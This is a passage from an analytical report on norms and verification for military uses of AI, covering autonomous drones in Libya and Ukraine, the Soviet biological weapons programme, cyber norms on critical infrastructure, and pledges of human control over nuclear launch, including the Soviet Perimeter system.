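In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive from Tripoli against the army of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later a UN panel of experts reported that these forces had "hunted down" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops with armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

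The panel did not say that a drone acting alone had killed anyone, or whether any Kargu-2 had attacked without a link, but some news outlets suggested that killer robots had hunted people for the first time. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it even harder to say which weapon had caused which casualties.

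The drone's maker, STM, had advertised the drone as using machine learning against targets including people. After the UN report appeared, STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any point before the strike, according to EurAsian Times. STM promoted the drone's autonomy to buyers but denied it to reporters, presumably because it thought the public would disapprove, which is a small sign of stigma. But neither statement is good evidence of what happened in Libya.

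More information might not have helped. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that the drones were probably somewhere between a killer robot and a dumb weapon. If they only locked on to objects and tracked them, they had more in common with a heat-seeking missile. Even taking such a drone apart would not always show what it can do. By contrast, UNIDIR has no doubt that the drones' presence in Libya violated a UN arms embargo. That breach can be established from the drones' location, without examining their software.

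In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, says people should ask whether the drones could spare civilians, the wounded and anyone trying to surrender, rather than whether they acted alone. Investigators would find Nasu's question easier to answer, because they can examine bodies and question survivors. But a rule based on that question would be about outcomes, so it would not single out machines.

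Investigators learned much more from a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drones examined had video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the onboard computer was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain and templates of targets, including propane tanks. The Insider reports that people had still chosen the petrol station, and that the software picked a target only in the last part of the flight.

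This evidence survived largely because the Russians had not bothered to hide it. Encryption and a dummy antenna, both cheap, would have concealed most of it. If armies faced a real penalty for autonomous attacks, they would have a reason to add both, and investigators would probably learn less from wreckage.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections that might detect a breach. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

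In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

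Meanwhile the United States had probably raised a false alarm in 1981, when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying people in South-East Asia with fungal toxins, which became known as "yellow rain". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others examined samples, found them full of pollen and concluded that they were bee droppings. Soviet scientists also wrongly suspected the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

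With detection this poor and false alarms on both sides, the game predicts that restraint should end. Yet the United States never restarted its own programme, and no government left the treaty to claim a right to biological weapons when the truth came out. More than 180 countries now belong to it. One explanation is that the taboo was strong. Another is that the United States had given up these weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for germs. A country with so little to gain from a breach does not need to watch its rivals closely. Both explanations are probably right, but the second makes the case less encouraging for norms against AI uses that armies badly want.

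Soviet secrecy about biological weapons is some evidence that the norm had force, because it suggests that Soviet leaders expected other governments to be appalled. Secrecy alone would not show this, since they also concealed many things that nobody would have found shameful, and a surprise attack with germs would have depended on secrecy anyway. But a weapon can deter only an enemy who knows about it, which is why they paraded nuclear missiles through Moscow. By hiding their biological weapons, they gave up any deterrent value these might have had. The secrecy doesn't suggest that they were appalled themselves, since they had so many people working on plague.

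The programme also broke only part of the prohibition, since there is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using these weapons in war after it signed the treaty. An epidemic among enemy troops would have been much harder to hide than a laboratory. A norm against an AI use could survive a hidden breach in the same way if people still regarded the breach as disgraceful when they learned of it. But it took a defector and the collapse of the Soviet Union to expose this breach. Even that did not settle the matter, because the United States has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

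### Why governments refuse inspections

Governments seldom agree to inspections, even though inspections seem the obvious remedy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model of one state that might arm and a rival that might monitor it. The rival has to see enough to catch cheating, but if it learns too much, it may do better by attacking, or by building the right weapons of its own, than by keeping the agreement. For example, an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how well the base is defended.

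In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal without perfect monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether they were complying. But if inspections also reveal other secrets, there may be no level of access that satisfies one side and is safe for the other.

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had also hidden parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. American intelligence agencies were therefore not surprised by the lack of direct evidence in 2002, and they presumed that the programmes continued. The United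 States invaded the following year. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a breach but never reports one that didn't happen, so q is zero. Their own example suggests that false alarms are too important to leave out.

The conflict between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the economy rely on them. Battleships don't look like cargo ships, so governments between the world wars could limit them and check compliance by spying. Uranium for a bomb comes from the same kind of plant as reactor fuel, but these plants hold few unrelated secrets, so most countries let inspectors in. Drones and cyber weapons resemble civilian technology and are also used nearly everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe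 identify five technologies of this type and find only one real agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

They expect AI to join this group and think efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. Their own historical account gives some reason to doubt that these challenges are permanent. In the early 1960s American officials could not tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space rockets and demanded inspections, which Moscow refused. By the 1970s the missiles, unlike the space rockets, sat in underground silos, so the United States could tell them apart without inspections. Governments might likewise build some AI systems in ways outsiders can recognise, though they would need a reason to.

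Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, since others can observe the effects of behaviour. The Geneva Protocol did this by restricting only the use of chemical and biological weapons. But nobody can respond until the damage is done, which rules out this approach for a nuclear launch. The approach is also difficult to apply to autonomous weapons, because people near a drone strike can observe its effects but not how the drone chose its target, which is what campaigners object to.

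### What could outsiders check?

A log could record that choice, including what the sensors detected, what the software proposed, who approved it and how long they took. Digital signatures can reveal whether someone altered a log afterwards, but they can't show that the log was accurate to begin with or that the army put one in every drone. Logs work best when the party keeping them wants to know the truth, as an army does when it investigates its own mistakes. An AI company can also keep records of what its users ask for, but it has none for a model that people run on their own computers.

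Some autonomous weapons leave even their users with little evidence of what they did. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a test from around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar, then found and attacked targets by themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that such weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones checked afterwards and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed them.

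Inspectors could check hardware more easily than software, which a government can replace once they leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limits on features visible from outside, such as a drone's size, weight or payload. States could also require every armed drone to carry a working radio link. An inspector could check the link in minutes, but it would only prove that a person could have been in control. For nuclear forces, inspectors would need to establish whether any connection lets a warning computer fire a missile without a person. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival trace the wiring of its command system, because the rival would learn how to disable it.

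Governments could more easily exchange their test procedures. One army might tell another how it checks that a drone can recognise an ambulance, and what it does with drones that fail, without handing over the software or the results. This would help reduce false alarms, because a government that knew how its rival tested weapons would have some basis for judging whether a dreadful strike was a malfunction or a policy. In the game above, cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 5 per cent lowers the detection rate needed from 73 to 53 per cent. The exchange would catch hardly any cheating, since an army can describe excellent tests and then skip them.

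The breaches in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Ukraine all became known through insiders. Insiders can explain what software does and what officers intended, which satellites cannot photograph. But they come forward unpredictably, and Pasechnik did so fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Some also lie. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball invented the mobile germ laboratories that the United States cited before invading in 2003. Insiders are most likely to expose a breach that involves many people, so a large programme to build autonomous drones would be hard to keep secret. A change to nuclear command software could be easier to hide, because it might involve only a few dozen people with high security clearances, in countries that can imprison them for talking.

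Checks on computing hardware have the most enthusiastic advocates. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements have had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors did, most notably in Iraq. He proposes a similar system for the thousands of specialised chips that companies use to train large AI models. Mechanisms built into the chips would help inspectors check that a training run had followed agreed rules, ideally without exposing the data or the model. States would have to disclose where their data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union once did with their nuclear weapon bases.

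Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing inspection methods that are secure, private and affordable. Barnett and Scher, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, still list how to monitor known computing hardware among the open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). These checks would also cover the training of large models rather than the uses that people want to make taboo. They could help governments track who can build a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens, but they would not reveal what anyone asked it. They would miss small autonomous weapons almost entirely, because such weapons can run on civilian computers. The one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was of a type that sells from several hundred dollars, according to dev.ua.

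## What do the norms against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure show?

Governments have already tried to agree on a norm for hacking, which is about as hard to monitor as AI. Hackers who break into a power company use ordinary computers and many of the same skills as its defenders, and the company may not notice them for years. In 2015 every UN member endorsed a norm against using hacking to damage another country's critical infrastructure, which broadly means systems a society depends on, such as electricity and water. Several states have attacked infrastructure since then, so there is now a decade of evidence on how much the norm restrains states.

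### What states agreed to

In June 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One was that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". The United States had wanted this norm, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* notes. Under other norms, states should not attack the emergency teams that other countries rely on to deal with hackers, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

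The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) calls the norms voluntary and makes a large exception, saying they do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The infrastructure norm covers only activity that violates a state's legal obligations. A government at war could therefore argue that a power station supplying the enemy's army was a lawful target for malware, just as it might be for a missile. Governments also disagree about what the law forbids in peacetime. By October 2026 only 37 states had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026).

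On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to call on all members to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine.

All UN members still reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and on 11 July 2025 they agreed to create the UN's first permanent forum on cyber security. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes this as the result of four years of negotiation. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in July 2026. It will meet every year and hold a review conference every five years. Its working groups, one of which covers new threats to critical infrastructure, were due to start on 7 December 2026.

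Keeping Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States in one negotiation during a war is an achievement. But the Global Mechanism has no investigators, unlike the OPCW, and no procedure for punishing a breach. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session. Other delegations at the session argued over which outside organisations could attend. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that requiring consensus could lead to paralysis.

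### What states did

The table covers four operations from the norm's first decade and one from the end of 2025. The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service, and the FSB is its main security service.

| Operation | Effect | Accused | Time until attribution | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | About 230,000 people lost power for one to six hours | GRU | Days for Ukraine, about four years for Britain | EU sanctions and US criminal charges in 2020 |
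| Ukraine's power grid, December 2016 | A fifth of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | GRU | About three years for Britain | The same sanctions and charges |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers around the world, causing some $10 billion in damage | GRU | Under eight months for Britain and the United States | US sanctions in 2018, then the same measures in 2020 |
| Volt Typhoon, from mid-2021 | Hidden access to American infrastructure, with no known disruption | China | About two years | Loss of hijacked devices |
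| Poland's energy sector, December 2025 | Attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, without widespread disruption | FSB | A month for Poland's response team, over six months for Britain and the EU | Public accusation |

In the 2015 attack, operators at a Ukrainian power company watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open one circuit breaker after another. The hackers also sabotaged the devices that let operators control substations remotely, so engineers had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. A year later, malware automated much of this process in an attack on a substation near Kyiv.

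NotPetya was far more destructive. The GRU's hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It demanded a ransom, but victims had no real way to recover their data. In February 2018 the White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". The following month the US Treasury sanctioned the GRU, which was already under American sanctions. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and the attacks on the grid, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely.

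Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-backed hacking group that has broken into American ports, water utilities, energy companies and other infrastructure. The United States, its closest intelligence partners and Microsoft exposed it on 24 May 2023. Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*).

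The hacking continued after it was exposed. In early 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its traffic. The group came to rely more on another method. It assembles a chain of hijacked routers and other equipment, uses it for about four hours and then takes it apart. It can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen have warned hundreds of victims, according to Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*. In August 2026 American authorities also seized internet domains used by a long-running hacking operation linked to China, whose targets included the Energy Department and power companies, according to Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.

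### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked wind and solar farms across Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They used wipers, programs that destroy data. Investigators later found that the attackers had reached a second heating plant. The government's response team, CERT Polska, blamed a group linked to the FSB within about a month, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firms ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group. Britain and the EU formally blamed the FSB in July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

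Iran's hackers may have done more actual damage in 2026, though to a smaller target. In August, The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days. Officials said the national grid had not been at risk, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026). CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026) notes that Iran-linked hackers are also believed to have targeted water systems in a dozen American states in the same month as the plant attack.

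The United States had promoted the infrastructure norm, but it seems to have attacked a power grid itself, which is very close to a breach. In January 2026 much of Caracas went dark while American forces were seizing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump boasted to reporters that American expertise had turned off the lights, and officials later told The New York Times that a cyberattack was responsible, though physical attacks may have caused part of the blackout. The administration could call this a lawful part of a military operation, but many governments thought the operation itself was illegal.

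### Is the norm empty?

The simplest reading of this record is that the norm is empty. Russia attacked a neighbour's grid on the day the UN endorsed the norm, and again a year later. The penalties were late and mild. Ferren, Segal and Doshi judge in *The Cyber Gap* that American efforts to deter China have not changed its behaviour. American cyber operations have disrupted individual campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity. The repeated game described earlier relied on the assumption that attackers would lose a lot if a breach was detected, but here victims have detected many breaches and the attackers have lost little.

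On the other reading, states have stayed below a threshold of lethal, openly acknowledged attacks, and victims can cite the norm when they blame those who come close to it. There is no confirmed case of a state's cyberattack on infrastructure directly killing anyone, and states almost always deny responsibility. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled modems on a satellite network, which also cut remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. When the EU blamed Russia that May, it said Russia had violated expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. The White House had not mentioned the UN norms in its statement on NotPetya four years earlier.

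A shared vocabulary is somewhat useful because it lets Poland accuse Russia of breaking a commitment to everyone, rather than only of harming Poland. But the attacks will continue unless blame has consequences for the offender, and the EU's earlier statements evidently did not deter the FSB.

Denial is also ambiguous evidence, as it was for the Soviet biological weapons programme, because hackers have a practical reason to hide: a victim who finds them will shut them out. China's behaviour is more revealing, because its public and private statements differ. In public it has accused the United States of inventing the Volt Typhoon story. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in December 2024, and that most of the Americans present took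 this as a tacit admission. China apparently wanted Washington to know about the threat without having to defend it publicly. This suggests that Chinese officials expected open acknowledgement to damage their reputation or provoke retaliation.

Trump's remarks about Caracas are evidence against the second reading, which will lose much of its support if leaders begin to claim credit for blackouts.

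### Restraint or lack of opportunity?

The absence of deaths could mean that states hold back, or that killing people with malware is difficult. Several kinds of evidence help separate these explanations, and most count against restraint as the explanation.

Malware often reveals what an attacker was trying to do. An observer who looked only at casualties would mistake the failures in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland for restraint. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the hackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 had also tried to disable devices that protect electrical equipment, probably so that restoring the power would cause physical damage. They seem to have failed because of a programming mistake. In 2017 other hackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system, which exists to prevent explosions and toxic gas leaks, and were discovered when they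 accidentally shut the plant down. The US Treasury later linked their malware to a Russian government institute. The wipers used in Poland were also meant to destroy things.

Since October 2022 Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukrainian power stations, killing people and leaving millions without electricity. Its leaders clearly have no general objection to cutting off civilians' power, so the smaller effects of their cyberattacks on Ukraine probably reflect the limits of malware rather than restraint. At most, they might hesitate to attack the grid of a country they are not at war with, and the attack on Poland makes even that doubtful.

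The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had access to American infrastructure and did not use it to cause disruption, but this is poor evidence of restraint because the group has a good reason to wait. Turning off a water system today would reveal the group's access and invite retaliation, while keeping that access could help China in a war over Taiwan.

Better evidence would come from a government that had access, stood to gain from using it and had little reason to fear retaliation, yet refused. One partial example predates the 2015 norms. In 2011 the Obama administration considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences, and Libya could not have responded in kind. The New York Times reported that officials decided against it partly because they feared setting a precedent for Russia and China. Paul would expect this reasoning under a tradition of non-use. But the target was military, and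 fifteen years later the same worry did not stop the operation in Caracas.

AI may soon put these norms to a harder test. Ferren and colleagues write that AI models can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, though the same models can help repair software at scale. If more governments become able to cause long blackouts and still don't, lack of opportunity will be a much weaker explanation for their restraint. If they start causing them, it will seem that such blackouts used to be rare because few attackers knew how to cause them.

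### What carries over to AI

The norm against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure covers using access to cause harm, but not planting that access. Volt Typhoon arguably hasn't broken the norm, since hidden access alone doesn't damage a water utility or impair its service. The United States had its own reasons not to extend the norm to hidden access. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American cyber forces had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

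Norms on AI could have the same gap. An army might buy drones with an autonomous mode that it keeps switched off, or a nuclear command might install software that could send a launch order but is currently used only for advice. If a norm covers only use, both comply until someone changes a setting. Because a ban on use alone would give almost no warning, a norm on nuclear launch would need to forbid connecting the software to the missiles, even though that is hard to verify.

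Proxies cause a different problem. Under the 2015 norms a state should not "knowingly" support attacks or let others launch them from its territory, but a government's knowledge is very hard to prove. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released water for about four hours. Norway's domestic intelligence chief blamed pro-Russian hackers, which left open how much the Russian government knew. At the July 2026 session, delegates complained that states were using such groups to make their denials plausible, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*.

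States could similarly use militias to test autonomous weapons while denying that they had approved any particular attack. A government may also genuinely not know that a company on its territory is letting customers use AI to help make a pathogen. A norm that required governments to take specific precautions would be easier to apply than one that depended on what they knew. For example, investigators could check whether a government had required AI companies to screen for requests about nerve agents, without having to prove that any official wanted a terrorist to get one.

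The infrastructure norm is also ambiguous in scope, because each state decides for itself what counts as critical. The United States lists 16 sectors, and its "commercial facilities" sector includes casinos and film studios. Few people would be horrified by an attack on a casino's booking system. In June 2021 President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits, and critics asked whether this meant that attacks on everything else were acceptable. When a norm is broad, breaches become routine and people get used to them. Norms for AI should therefore begin with a few uses that nearly everyone would find shocking, even if this leaves out many harmful ones.

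Cyber norms have made the most progress in public attribution. Britain took about four years to formally blame Russia for the 2015 blackout, but in 2022 the EU, Britain and the United States blamed it for the satellite attack within eleven weeks. When several governments make an accusation together, each is less exposed to retaliation, and outsiders have more reason to believe the accusation. Attribution was slower in Poland's case, and investigators also disagreed about which group carried out the attack. That disagreement matters for criminal charges, but much less for a norm addressed to states, as long as both suspected groups work for the same government.

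An obvious weakness of these coalitions is that their members are mostly American allies. Russia and China dismiss their findings, and other governments that distrust Washington can too. The coalitions also depend heavily on private security firms, which see attacks on thousands of customers and can recognise code they have seen before. AI companies could do something similar for chemical and biological weapons by comparing what suspicious users ask their models. Nobody outside the armed forces has a comparable view of autonomous weapons or nuclear command systems.

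Diplomats are already trying to apply the cyber framework to AI. In September 2026 UNIDIR published Lopez Conte's *From Cyberspace to AI*, which examines the framework's lessons for talks on military AI. But the political starting point is worse for AI. In 2025 the United States joined the consensus on the cyber forum but voted against a resolution on military AI in the same UN committee. It said in its *Explanation of vote* that it would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI. The committee adopted the resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Despite this majority, supporters of a UN norm on military AI could not accuse the United States of breaking its own commitment, as the EU accused Russia of doing in 2022.

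## How firm is the promise that only humans will launch nuclear weapons?

Rival governments have come closer to agreement on nuclear launch than on any other use of AI. The United States, China, Britain and France have all said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But when the UN General Assembly demanded human control in December 2025, no country with nuclear weapons, including these four, voted in favour.

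### What governments have promised

The promises are recent. In 2022 the United States said in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of its nuclear policy, that it would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It made much the same promise that year in a joint paper with Britain and France. Britain separately said that its nuclear weapons would stay under human political control however it used AI.

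Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 put part of this into law. It states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action, but it sets no penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

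On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had never said this together. The statement did not define "human control", and Biden left office two months later.

| Commitment | What should stay under human control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | National policy |
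| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Understanding between two leaders |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The carrying out of the president's decision | Statement of policy in US law |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| Conference of the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons | Call by 75 states without nuclear weapons |

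If software detects an attack, judges that it is real and drafts a response, and the president approves the response, that satisfies the Biden–Xi wording, which covers only the last step. The 2022 wording also covers "informing" the decision, so people would have to take part in the earlier steps, though an officer watching a screen might be enough.

Russia has made no such pledge, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). The United States has also had trouble getting other countries to adopt its wording. The draft declaration on military AI that it proposed in February 2023 included the promise about nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed that November left it out.

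### Why they did not vote for it

Mexico introduced the UN resolution after three months of consultations and assured delegates that the resolution would create no new process and cost the UN nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

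The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning of attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear states to publish doctrines saying that systems that include AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also takes note of the Biden–Xi affirmation and the promise by Britain and France, quoting both, but all four governments declined to support it.

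RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the United States, Britain and France objected to the resolution because it did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to command systems, and that China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems and overlooked differences in how states run these systems and how much they disclose.

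The objection about benefits has some merit. The resolution mentions ways AI could help disarmament, such as verification, but no benefits of AI in early warning, where armed forces want to use it. A demand for control over whole systems could also later become an argument against particular kinds of software. Still, one more sentence about benefits seems unlikely to have won over all four governments. The text repeatedly refers to eliminating nuclear weapons, which none of them is about to accept, and the United States opposed any UN control over AI.

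None of the reasons RSIS reports is a defence of letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The vote is therefore poor evidence that any of these governments wants automated launch, and much better evidence that they don't want other countries to define human control for them. RSIS suggests their opposition shows that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations nuclear states would rather avoid. Perhaps it does, but a large vote in favour would have seemed to show the same thing.

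The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026. Other forums made little progress with the nuclear powers that year. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which five of them belong, failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, at a meeting that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on those states to ensure human control, the Associated Press reported in WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

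The 118 votes are well past Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states, but they include none of the nine nuclear-armed states, which matter most. Mexico may have some room to compromise with them. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that shortly before the December conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that the speed of AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis, but acknowledged that AI might also help identify threats more accurately.

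### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union went further towards automatic retaliation than any other country is known to have gone. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a reply. In the 1980s they brought into service a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe most of the sequence, and former Soviet officers have described the last step:

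1. Someone activates the system, presumably in a crisis.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watches for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and passes the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.
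5. If the officer decides to go ahead, special rockets take off and transmit launch orders by radio to the missiles that have survived.

A person therefore still made the final decision. By most accounts, Soviet designers considered a version with nobody in the bunker, and their superiors rejected it. This is encouraging, because a government with an unusually strong motive to automate still wanted a human to decide. But the officer would have known little beyond the machine's report that nuclear weapons had exploded and Moscow had gone silent. To refuse to fire, the officer would have had to doubt that report during what looked like a nuclear war.

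Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, later defended it as a safeguard. He argued that leaders who were sure retaliation would happen without them did not have to fire on the first doubtful warning. His argument has merit, because a system of this kind takes some control away from people after an attack but may give them more time to think beforehand. Perimeter may still be active in some form.

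In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president with fewer minutes to respond. An enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought it could destroy the American command system before any order went out. In their view, a system that used AI to detect an attack and carry out responses chosen in advance would remove that temptation.

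The proposal has two problems. American missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so retaliation does not depend on a few minutes, although the submarines would still need to receive an order. The proposal is also more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions. A system built for speed would have to act on a warning, and warnings can be wrong. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported an American attack. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command as an attack.

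General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was asked about the proposal a few weeks after it appeared. He was one of the American government's keenest advocates of military AI, but said his immediate answer was no.

### Would an automated threat work better?

A leader might also want automated launch to win a confrontation. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning. Handing the launch decision to a computer similarly makes the threat easier to believe, since a computer will not hold back from a suicidal attack unless someone has programmed it to.

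They tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, all using the same story, set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

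In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did. Among them, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Overall support for defying him was still between 42 and 47 per cent. People also thought an accidental nuclear launch was over 13 points more likely under automation.

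The wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because people read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. People again found the automated threat more believable. It also seemed to make them less willing to defy Putin, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

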